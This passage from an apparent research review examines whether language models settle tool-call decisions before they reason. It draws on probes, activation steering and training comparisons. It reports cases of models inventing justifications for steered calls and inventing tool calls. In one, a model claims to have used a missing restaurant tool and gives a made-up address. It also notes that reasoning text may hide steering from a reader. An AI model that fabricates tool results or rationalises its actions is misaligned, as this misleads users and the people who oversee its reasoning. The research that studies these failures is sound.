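Deleting all the reasoning lowered scores by 16 points on the software tasks and nine on MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use. That is far more than the slight difference between no reasoning and low effort, although that difference is an average over more benchmarks. The likely reason is that a model with reasoning switched off can adapt by writing more in its replies, while a model whose reasoning has just been deleted may act as if it had already worked through the problem. Deleting reasoning may therefore overstate how much the model needs it, and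 switching it off may lead to an underestimate.

Old reasoning can hurt an agent's performance. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting an agent's past thinking raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. Reasoning might help with the next call but distract the agent ten calls later. The number of calls also varied widely depending on what was deleted, because changing one decision alters every result the agent sees afterwards.

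### Training, limits and the rest of the system

A model's behaviour with thinking on and off may also reflect different training. In some model families, the thinking and non-thinking versions are separate models, like the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that *Screenshots or Tools?* compared. Other models have several effort settings, and Sun and colleagues describe how much these differ between developers. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, whereas Qwen3's budget works by interrupting the reasoning. In training Kimi K3, its developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, which for agentic tasks included the arguments of tool calls. Kimi K3's effort setting could therefore affect its calls directly, even if the reasoning text had no influence on them.

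Limiting the length of reasoning can make thinking look harmful when it would otherwise help. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of tasks about molecules with thinking off, but in only 12% with thinking on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. In a related test without tool calls, the same limit cut off 84% of the model's reasoning, so the low call rate may be due more to the limit than to thinking. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative game about a simulated bomb. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and 59.7% with no limit. The gain from limited thinking was about a quarter of the gain from unlimited thinking.

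It also matters which part of the system does the thinking. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system from Qwen3-8B models. An orchestrator plans the work, and sub-agents search the web, run code and read files. They switched thinking on separately for each role and measured accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, and on AIME mathematics problems.

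| Thinking on for | GAIA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% |
| Both | 24.8% | 55.0% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from turning thinking on in the orchestrator. With thinking on, the orchestrator also finished in fewer turns (2.0 instead of 3.6) and made fewer tool calls (1.1 instead of 2.7), so it often succeeded by delegating less.

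These scores are for whole tasks, so an improvement could come from better tool calls, better reasoning about the rest of the task, or both. When Żywot and colleagues ran the model without tools, thinking doubled its AIME score from 18.3% to 36.7%, so much of the improvement on AIME probably came from better mathematics. On GAIA, thinking added 3.7 points to the model without tools and 10.3 points to the orchestrator with tools, which is better evidence that thinking helped the system use its tools.

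## Tool decisions that can be read before reasoning begins

Switching thinking on or off can show that reasoning changed the outcome, but not when the model decided on its call. Some researchers have tried to find out by examining the numbers inside a model before it writes anything. From these they can often predict whether the model needs a tool and, separately, whether it will call one. Prediction alone can't establish that the reasoning merely justifies a choice the model has already made, and the experiments that intervene on the model don't rule out that the reasoning still matters.

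### Asking models whether they need a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to study whether models call tools only when they need them. (This is a different team from the one that compared effort levels.) It has 18 simulated environments and 2,700 test tasks, which cover three reasons for needing a tool. Each comes in easy, medium and hard versions:

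| What limits the model | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the calculation | 20 + 20 | (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298 |
| Knowledge | the capital of France | the "coolant class" of an invented task force |
| Keeping track of steps | the output of `print(2+3)` | the output of a loop that runs 111 times |

Without tools, the six tested models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. When they had tools, they used them for almost everything. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A task counts as solved if the final answer is correct, whether or not the model used a tool.

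Sun and colleagues then told the models to reason first about whether they could solve the task directly, and to act on their conclusion. This avoided some unnecessary calls on the 2,250 tasks that don't require a chain of calls. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%. When the prompt also described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 points of accuracy for each call saved per task on easy tasks and 34.7 points on hard ones, where tools mattered most.

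The two Llama models did far worse. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote that they were going to call a tool but then didn't produce a valid call. Over the 2,250 tasks, the smaller model went from 3,708 calls to two, and the larger one from 4,377 to none. Both scored lower than they did with no tools (42.7% and 53.0%), though those scores come from a test set that also includes the chained tasks.

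That is a very large negative effect of reasoning, but it isn't good evidence of bad judgement. The Llama models may often have concluded correctly that they needed a tool. They failed to turn that conclusion into a call, so this looks more like the formatting trouble that affected Qi's small models.

### Reading tool need from activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

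> probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. A probe this simple can't work out much by itself, so if it succeeds, the information must already be accessible in the activations.

Sun and colleagues labelled a task as needing a tool if the model had failed it without one. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks. They measured its performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple interpretation:

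> AUROC = the chance that a random task that needs a tool gets a higher score than a random task that doesn't

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the test tasks. The share of correct predictions is usually lower than the AUROC. For example, the Qwen3-14B probe had an AUROC of 0.957 and was right on about 89% of tasks.

A probe could do well on When2Tool without showing that models "already know" when to call tools, as the paper's title says they do. It could instead detect the long numbers and unfamiliar names that make many of the hard tasks hard. The medium tasks are a better test, and the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on them. When the researchers applied a When2Tool probe to six sets of ordinary factual questions without retraining it, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

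The researchers also trained a second probe, for Qwen3-4B only, to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one comparable setting, the original probe led to 84.8% accuracy and the difficulty probe to 82.2%, with almost the same number of calls. The original probe therefore seems to detect something specific to the model beyond task difficulty, but not much. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't make it independent of surface cues. Comparing it with a classifier given only the words of the request would better show how much the activations add.

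### Acting on the probe

The researchers then used the probe's prediction to choose the opening sentence of the model's response. If the predicted need for a tool was low, the response began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If it was high, the response began with a sentence saying that the model needed one. The model continued from there and could still do the opposite.

| Model | Accuracy, default | Calls, default | Accuracy, with probe | Calls, with probe |
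|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 2,709 | 88.3% | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 2,118 | 88.5% | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 2,211 | 92.4% | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 2,404 | 90.1% | 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 3,708 | 69.7% | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 4,377 | 88.3% | 2,871 |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, but one Llama model lost almost ten points and the other gained five. For the Qwen models, the method usually beat asking for reasoning and needed only one extra sentence of text.

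Sun and colleagues infer that reasoning about tool need is "largely superficial". But the comparison somewhat favors the probe, which had learned from 900 examples of what each model could and couldn't do without tools, while the reasoning model had no such feedback. Fine-tuning the models on the same 900 tasks didn't give them the probe's skill at judging when they needed tools. It improved their answers by two or three points, but Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B made slightly more tool calls.

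When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned first, its accuracy on the chained tasks rose from 21.2% to 55.7%. It rose to 59.2% when the response instead started with the probe's sentence, at a setting that discouraged nearly all calls. So even this large gain didn't require the model to reason about whether it needed a tool.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A probe for tool need predicts whether the model would fail without a tool, not whether it will call one, and the two can differ widely. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2026; not the R2IF team) measured this difference in four Qwen and Llama models. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted it as needing a tool for a question if any of its ten answers was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether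 it called the tool.

Models' decisions to call a tool did not match whether they needed one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Out of 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 needless calls and missed 140 necessary ones, whereas Llama-3.2-3B made 600 needless calls and missed 1,559 necessary ones.

The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word, the weights of the two probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. In most cases where the model's action didn't match the need, the need probe was right but the model didn't act on it. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B follow the need probe, these mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new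 arithmetic problems, but only from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. Need was also harder to read from the activations for factual questions, probably because hard sums usually look hard, while an obscure factual question can look just like an easy one.

Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. A high AUROC for predicting whether a tool is needed doesn't show that the model has decided whether to call one. A probe meant to study decisions has to predict the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

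### Predicting the model's own decision

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied tool decisions in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They let each model reason as usual, recorded whether it called a tool, and trained probes to predict that outcome from the model's activations at nine points, starting just before the first reasoning token. The tasks came from two benchmarks. When2Call tests whether a model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The other benchmark combined the irrelevance and simple cases from BFCL.

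Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it was close to 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions matched their final ones more than 80% of the time, and the final predictions almost always matched the model's action. Early and final predictions matched less often for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers tested less fully.

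Two unrelated predictions would agree about half the time if each favoured a call in 57% of cases, which is roughly the share of When2Call cases that call for a tool. Agreement of 80% therefore makes the early reading a good predictor of the final decision, but the two still differ in up to a fifth of cases. Some of these differences will be probe errors. In others, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, and if most of those changes were corrections, the reasoning could still add many points of accuracy. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how often the models decided correctly without reasoning, so their results don't show how much reasoning improves accuracy.

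### Steering the decision

To find out whether an early signal influences the decision, researchers have to change the signal inside the model, not just in the probe's input. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) removed the features that their tool-need probes relied on. They point out that this shows how the probes work but doesn't establish what causes the model's own call.

Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before reasoning over cases where the model went on to call a tool, did the same for cases where it didn't, and took the difference. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations in new cases:

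> v = (average activations before a call) − (average activations before no call)
>
> steered activations = original activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative one pushes it away. They tested 100 cases in each direction, all of which the model had originally decided the other way. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the greatest strength:

| Model and mode | When2Call, call suppressed | When2Call, call forced | BFCL, call suppressed | BFCL, call forced |
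|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered the model with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed none of the decisions, so the effect came from the tool-call direction rather than from general disruption.

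The largest α was 12 in most settings and 30 for GLM on BFCL, so the researchers added many times the average difference between cases with a tool call and cases without one. Even so, fewer than half of the decisions changed in eight of the twelve comparisons.

If the model had fixed its decision before reasoning, we would expect steering to work about equally well with and without thinking. With Qwen3-4B, it worked better with thinking in every comparison, by as much as 33 points. This is probably because the researchers added the vector both while the model read the prompt and at every step while it wrote. With thinking on, the vector influenced hundreds of reasoning tokens before the call, and that text could have influenced the call as well. Steering only at the end of the prompt and letting the model reason undisturbed would be a much better test of whether the early signal is enough.

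In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model had originally written more reasoning, on average, when steering changed its decision than when it didn't. For forced calls with Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens. Steering may mostly reverse decisions that were already close.

### Reasoning that justifies a forced call

In one When2Call case, the user says "play baby Shark" and the only available function is `set_volume`. Without steering, Qwen3-4B notes that the function can't play music and declines. When steered towards a call, it begins similarly, noting the same mismatch, but then suggests that the user might be asking for the song through the volume function, decides that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and makes that call. Someone who read only this text would see a poor argument for the call and no sign of the steering.

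Steering can also stop a model from making an appropriate call. In one case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the probe predicted a call with over 99.9% probability. When steered away from calling, the model reasoned that the user hadn't given a state, while the function's example was "New York, NY". It wrote almost three times as much as it had without steering and ended by asking for the city and state. In another case, the steered model wrote more than three times as much as it considered whether a weather function accepts Mexican states, but it still made the same call.

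Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered and unsteered responses. The two judges agreed on a category for 161 forced calls. In 156 of these, the steered response either invented support for the call, such as an argument value or an intention the user never expressed, or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 suppressed calls. Only four of these involved invented support, while in 61 the model hesitated at length or visibly wavered.

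So made-up justifications occur mainly in forced calls. The test's design may partly explain this. If no function fits or the user left out a required detail, the model can hardly make a call without inventing something, whether or not the reasoning came after the decision.

The transcripts also fit two causal explanations. The vector might have determined the tool call directly, and the model then wrote reasoning to justify it. Or the vector might have led the model to write a bad argument, which it then followed. Either could produce the same paragraph about the volume function. Telling them apart requires changing the reasoning text without directly changing the activations.

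### A vector that switches calls on and off

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked more closely at where the call decision forms. They turned thinking off, so a call showed up as the first token the model wrote. They collected 500 pairs of coding requests that were identical except for the verb. Qwen3-8B called a file-writing tool when asked to "save" a function, but replied in text when asked to "explore" the same function.

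The researchers copied activations from one prompt in a pair to the other, layer by layer. At layer 24 of the model's 36, copying only the activations at the last token of the prompt produced a call every time. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at that layer and token. Adding this vector once, unscaled, at a single position turned every text reply in the test set into a call, and subtracting it stopped every call.

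These pairs were easy to steer, because the researchers had kept only those in which the verb changed the outcome. The same vector also worked in customer service conversations from τ²-bench, which had 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. It stopped 36.7% of calls and induced one in 70.0% of the cases where the model had been about to reply in text. A random vector of the same size stopped 1.5% of calls and induced none. Vectors for six other models worked too, though unevenly. For example, the vector for Qwen3.5-4B stopped 88.4% of its calls but induced new ones in only 7.5% of cases.

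The model called a tool by default. With a neutral verb such as "handle", the average probability of a call was 85%, while verbs like "explore" lowered it to less than 1%. Most of the tendency to call came from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a call, and without that part the model almost never made one. This may help explain why the models in When2Tool called tools for sums they could do themselves.

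This is stronger evidence than a probe can give that a compact internal state controls whether Qwen3-8B makes a call. But the model had no chance to reason, so the decision had to be fixed before its first word. The experiment doesn't show whether the state is also fixed that early when the model first reasons for hundreds of words. Measuring the state at intervals during the reasoning would help to answer this.

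### When an early reading isn't a decision

Gong and colleagues also trained probes to tell the two kinds of request apart, and the probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 within the first two layers of all seven models. In Qwen3-8B, the state that controls whether the model calls a tool doesn't form until around layers 20 to 23, so the early probes were presumably detecting the verb rather than the decision. The effect of a verb depends on the available tools. A request to "review" code produced a call 4% of the time when the tool wrote files and 100% of the time when it submitted reviews. A probe that treated "review" as a sign of no call would therefore be accurate with the first tool but not with the second.

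The same problem could affect the probes for reasoning models. Some When2Call cases come with an empty list of tools, so anyone who saw the prompt could guess that the model probably won't call one. In BFCL's irrelevance cases, the function often has nothing to do with the request. Every case like this raises the AUROC, even if the model doesn't decide until it has reasoned, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the reasoning is pointless.

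A probe can also pick up what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, taken just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. But with a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate.

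For tool calls, this is mostly a reason to discount the probe's near-perfect accuracy at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to write a call or a reply. It matters less for predictions made before the reasoning, because the call is still far off. Even there, the probe might detect how the reasoning will begin.

In at least one setting, the decision can't be read before reasoning begins. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, its decision became readable only during the reasoning, but after they fine-tuned it to decide directly, the decision was readable at the prompt. Choosing whether to speak is similar to choosing whether to call a tool, since both are choices between acting and not acting. Mendi and Bent also warn that probes can look better than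 they are when one outcome is much more common or when the text reveals the answer.

Reasoning mode also changed what the original model did. With reasoning, it spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without reasoning. But it also missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* found the same trade-off for tool calls. Both results would be hard to explain if the model always made the same choice it would have made without reasoning.

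### What the call decision leaves out

All of these probes and vectors concern only whether the model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues say they didn't evaluate whether the model picked the right tool or filled in valid arguments, and Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes only on the choice between a call and no call.

Before generating any text, a model might already be certain to call the weather function for the San Francisco request, but still use its reasoning to work out that the location needs a state. Calls with and without the state would count as the same decision in these experiments.

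In Qi's experiments, every task required a call, and Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly always attempted one, with or without reasoning. Its 20-point gain from brief reasoning came from choosing the right function, so an early decision to call something can't explain it. Training probes to predict the function name or a particular argument value, on tasks that all require a call, would test whether the model also makes those choices before reasoning.

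## Training with and without a reasoning step

Researchers can study a model after training with probes and steering vectors, but they can also train two versions of the same model, one that reasons before each tool call and one that doesn't. In the main experiment of this kind, the reasoning version became better at tasks that needed tools, but also far more likely to invent tool calls. It is hard to tell how much of that came from the reasoning, because this version also learned more from the same data.

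### Requests that no tool can meet

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how often models call a tool that doesn't exist or an available one that can't do what the user asked. Their benchmark has two tests of 296 requests each. ChatGPT-4o wrote the requests, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from memory.

In the no-tool test, the model has no tools, but the user asks it to use one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address` to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the only tool available does something else. For example, one user wants to reroute a vehicle around roadworks, but the tool updates the vehicle's sensor calibration. In both tests, the model should say that it doesn't have the right tool. The distractor test is much like BFCL's irrelevance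 cases.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses. A response counts as wrong if it treats the missing tool as real, makes up a tool, or answers the request directly, since only the missing tool could have supplied the answer. A response may show the user how to call the tool in case they have it. The researchers checked some verdicts by hand and agreed with most of them, but they don't report the agreement rate.

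The no-tool score therefore includes some responses that contain no tool call. For example, before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B generated text claiming that it had used the restaurant tool and giving the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". That text would mislead the user, but it contained no call for a program to run.

### Two runs that differ in the reasoning block

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tools. One run required a block of reasoning before the model acted, and the other trained the model to call tools without reasoning first. Both runs used the same data, reward and settings.

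| Training | Invented calls, no-tool test | Invented calls, distractor test | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| With reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

On the no-tool test, training without reasoning added about 20 invented calls out of 296, some of which could be due to chance. Training with reasoning added about 164.

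The published examples don't show that the reasoning text itself caused the invented calls. In the rerouting case, the reasoning-trained model's published response is labelled a hallucination, but it contains only a block of reasoning and no tool call. The reasoning suggests that updating the calibration "might help in choosing the best route". The original model gave much the same reason and did call the tool.

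The prompt in the no-tool test contains no instruction to reason. When a user asked the reasoning-trained model to transfer $500 and the required tool was missing, the model agreed and wrote the call in Python without reasoning first. So the table shows the effect of *training* with reasoning, which may differ from the effect of writing out reasoning before a particular call. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to suppress the trained model's reasoning during the test.

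### The reasoning run also learned more

Task reward rose by 0.23 with reasoning and by only 0.06 without it. Every SynTool task can be solved with the tools supplied, so refusing never earned a reward. A model that learned these tasks better might also learn more firmly that it should always use a tool, whether or not it had reasoned.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose invented calls rise in proportion to task reward, at the rate seen in the run without reasoning. At a reward of 0.45, that run would then reach:

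> no-tool test: 34.8 + (6.6 ÷ 0.06) × 0.23 ≈ 60%
>
> distractor test: 54.7 + (8.9 ÷ 0.06) × 0.23 ≈ 89%

The reasoning run reached 90.2% and 100%. On this estimate, learning more would explain nearly half of its increase on the no-tool test and about three quarters on the distractor test. The estimate assumes a straight line, which there is no particular reason to expect, and extrapolates from a gain of only 0.06. These shares could therefore be far off, but the difference in learning is too large to ignore.

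Yin and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the reasoning-trained model's invented calls. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered them only to 87.5% and 98.9%. They then trained it on pairs of responses, favouring a refusal when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available. Invented calls fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but task reward also fell, to 0.34. On all three measures, this model is between the two original runs, as we would expect if the rate of invented calls depends mostly on skill at SynTool. This is weak support for that explanation, though, because the extra training targeted refusals directly.

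A fairer comparison would use models with equal rewards. The researchers saved the reasoning run every 100 steps, so they could have tested an early version with a reward near 0.28 against the finished run without reasoning, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

### Mathematics training and thinking modes

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B only on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. As the model got better at mathematics, it invented more calls on both tests, so this problem can get worse even without training on tool calls. But they didn't repeat the mathematics training without reasoning, so the cause could be reinforcement learning in general rather than reasoning.

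The same Qwen3 model can run with its thinking mode on or off, so comparing the two modes doesn't depend on how much each version learned.

| Model | No-tool test, off | No-tool test, on | Distractor test, off | Distractor test, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The only large difference is on the distractor test, where Qwen3-8B invented about 61 more calls with thinking on. The other differences are between 4 and 12 requests. The prompt may have contributed, because in this test the researchers instructed reasoning models to think first "and then conduct function calling". Still, this is the best evidence in the paper that reasoning at the time of the call can itself lead to invented calls.

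The researchers compared six more pairs of models, each with a standard version and a separate reasoning version. DeepSeek-R1 invented calls in 17.6% of no-tool cases, compared with 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Across all eight pairs and both tests, the reasoning version was worse in all 16 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but most of the pairs also differ in their training.

These results seem to conflict with *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, which found that thinking almost eliminated needless calls. The tasks and prompts were different, and they may have tested different skills. A model could be good at noticing that it doesn't need a tool but bad at noticing that the tool it needs is missing.

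Yin and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning disrupts how the model represents requests for tools. They measured the similarity of activations before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests. However, the SynTool model, which invented calls in up to 100% of cases, changed by similar amounts on mathematics and tool tasks. A disruption specific to tool requests therefore can't explain both runs.

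### When training never rewards a refusal

Ravikumar (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. When training rewards only correct answers, the model gains nothing by declining, so it learns to always attempt an answer. This would also explain the mathematics run, because every GSM8K problem has an answer. Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention on that test by 24% on average.

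Rewarding only the outcome can also make a model call tools more often than it needs to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model's tool use increased from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls during this kind of training. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) suggests a similar cause for unnecessary calls on image tasks, but notes that testing this explanation would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

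Yin and colleagues used the same reward in both SynTool runs, but invented calls rose much less in the run without reasoning. The reward alone therefore can't explain the rise, though it could work together with reasoning. If reasoning helps a model learn whatever behaviour is rewarded, and refusing never is, the model's ability to refuse will decline faster when it trains with reasoning.

Qian and colleagues found that training with a required reasoning block can even improve refusals. These are the shares of BFCL irrelevance cases that their models handled correctly:

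| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.1% | 62.2% |

Unlike SynTool, Qian and colleagues' training data included requests that the model should answer without a tool. That may be why the two larger Qwen models improved. They didn't train a version without reasoning, so we can't tell whether it would have done better or worse.

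### Tests that can show only the benefit

The reasoning-trained model in *The Reasoning Trap* improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks. Its instruction-following scores fell slightly, from 62.4% to 59.8% on one benchmark and from 60.8% to 59.4% on another. Anyone who ran only these tests would probably recommend the new model, even though it failed every distractor case.

To see how the mix of cases affects an overall score, combine the multi-turn tasks with the distractor test, where correct responses fell from 45.3% to zero. If *s* is the share of distractor cases:

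> change in overall accuracy = (1 − s) × 9.9 − s × 45.3

The model gains 9.9 points when the test has no distractor cases. The gain disappears when distractor cases make up about 18% of the test, and above that share the model scores lower than before.

Zhang and colleagues tested their Nemotron-Tool-N1 models on the four BFCL categories that require a call, leaving out irrelevance cases. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with a required reasoning format and another without the requirement. Requiring the format raised average accuracy from 81.94% to 84.82%, with most of the gain on live requests (76.24% to 80.38%). They conclude that structured reasoning is crucial for reliable tool use.

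But the test couldn't have detected an increase in invented calls on requests that no tool could meet. The reward also couldn't have encouraged plain-text refusals, because a response couldn't earn any reward without a block containing a tool call. The model trained without the format requirement may still have reasoned, since dropping the requirement doesn't prevent reasoning, and the researchers say they used the same prompt, which asks for reasoning, throughout training and evaluation.

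In another, more direct comparison, they fine-tuned the model on 5,518 examples of tool calls, either with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or without any reasoning. Average accuracy was 82.71% with the reasoning and 81.47% without it. The model could therefore learn most of what these tests measure from the calls alone.

### Rewarding longer reasoning

Testing a model on irrelevance cases can reveal a much larger loss than testing it on non-live calls. When Qian and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 70.6% on non-live calls and from 56.4% to 4.5% on irrelevance cases, so the model had almost stopped refusing.

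Longer reasoning may not fully explain the drop in refusals, because this model's refusals also fell sharply after other changes to the reward. The model handled only 16.4% of irrelevance cases correctly when the researchers gave the right format as much weight as the right call, and 12.2% when they rewarded only completely correct calls.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model are better evidence that length does harm. Its irrelevance score fell from 84.9% to 71.2% with the length reward, compared with about 78% after either of the other two changes. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.8%, so the effect isn't universal.

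### Reasoning in the examples a model imitates

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers questions about images. It can use one tool to enlarge part of the image and another to run Python code.

Each of the three training sets had 2,000 examples, a quarter of which used no tool. The rest made one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. Examples with more calls had less reasoning before each call. Each model was fine-tuned on one of the sets and then went through the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers.

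| Calls per tool-using example | Reasoning before each call, in tokens | Accuracy, tools available | Accuracy, no tools | Questions on which it used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.67% | 67.66% | 75.04% |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 67.66% | 70.56% | 20.82% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 66.24% | 68.90% | 5.38% |

The models were almost equally accurate with tools available, but one used a tool on three quarters of the questions and another on one in twenty. Hu and colleagues consider the first model's tool use better calibrated because access to tools didn't lower its accuracy. But access didn't raise its accuracy either, so many of its calls were probably unnecessary.

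Their mathematical model of the training gives a reason for the divergence. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of attempts without one. Under simplified assumptions:

> rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Tool use grows only if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one. After fine-tuning, the "4 or more" model was 20 points less accurate with access to tools than without, so it isn't surprising that it mostly stopped using them. Under the same formula, tool use can rise when tools help more often than they hurt, as it did in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*.

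The three sets differ in both the number of calls and the amount of reasoning, so comparing them can't show which one mattered. To study the reasoning separately, Hu and colleagues selected smaller sets of examples from the "4 or more" set, each with about a quarter of the original training text.

| Examples kept | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All | 66.24% |
| Longest average reasoning before each call | 69.75% |
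| Random | 66.67% |
| Random, with a similar mix of sources, tools, number of calls and lengths | 68.39% |
| Longest total reasoning | 65.15% |

Selecting training examples with long reasoning before each call beat random selection by 3.08 points. More than half of that advantage came from the mix of examples, since a random set with a similar mix was only 1.36 points behind. The remaining gap may be chance. When the researchers repeated training on the full set with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.08 points, and they report no repeated runs for the random sets. Over those three seeds, selecting for long reasoning beat the full set by an average of 2.11 points, compared with 3.51 in the main run.

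Another experiment used the same examples but deleted roughly half of the reasoning before each call, mostly from the middle. The researchers repeated the shortened examples twice as often to keep the total amount of reasoning about equal. Accuracy fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. This is more direct evidence that the reasoning in the examples matters, although cutting out the middle also makes the reasoning less coherent, which could itself lower accuracy.

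Training on the selected examples seems to have improved how the model used tools once it had decided to call one. Without tools, the models trained on the selected and full sets were about equally accurate (68.57% and 68.90%). Access to tools raised the first model's accuracy by 1.18 points and lowered the second's by 2.66. In one chart question, the full-set model treated 4G revenue as the total and used the wrong denominator in its code. The selected-set model first added up the revenue from all four network generations and got the right percentage.

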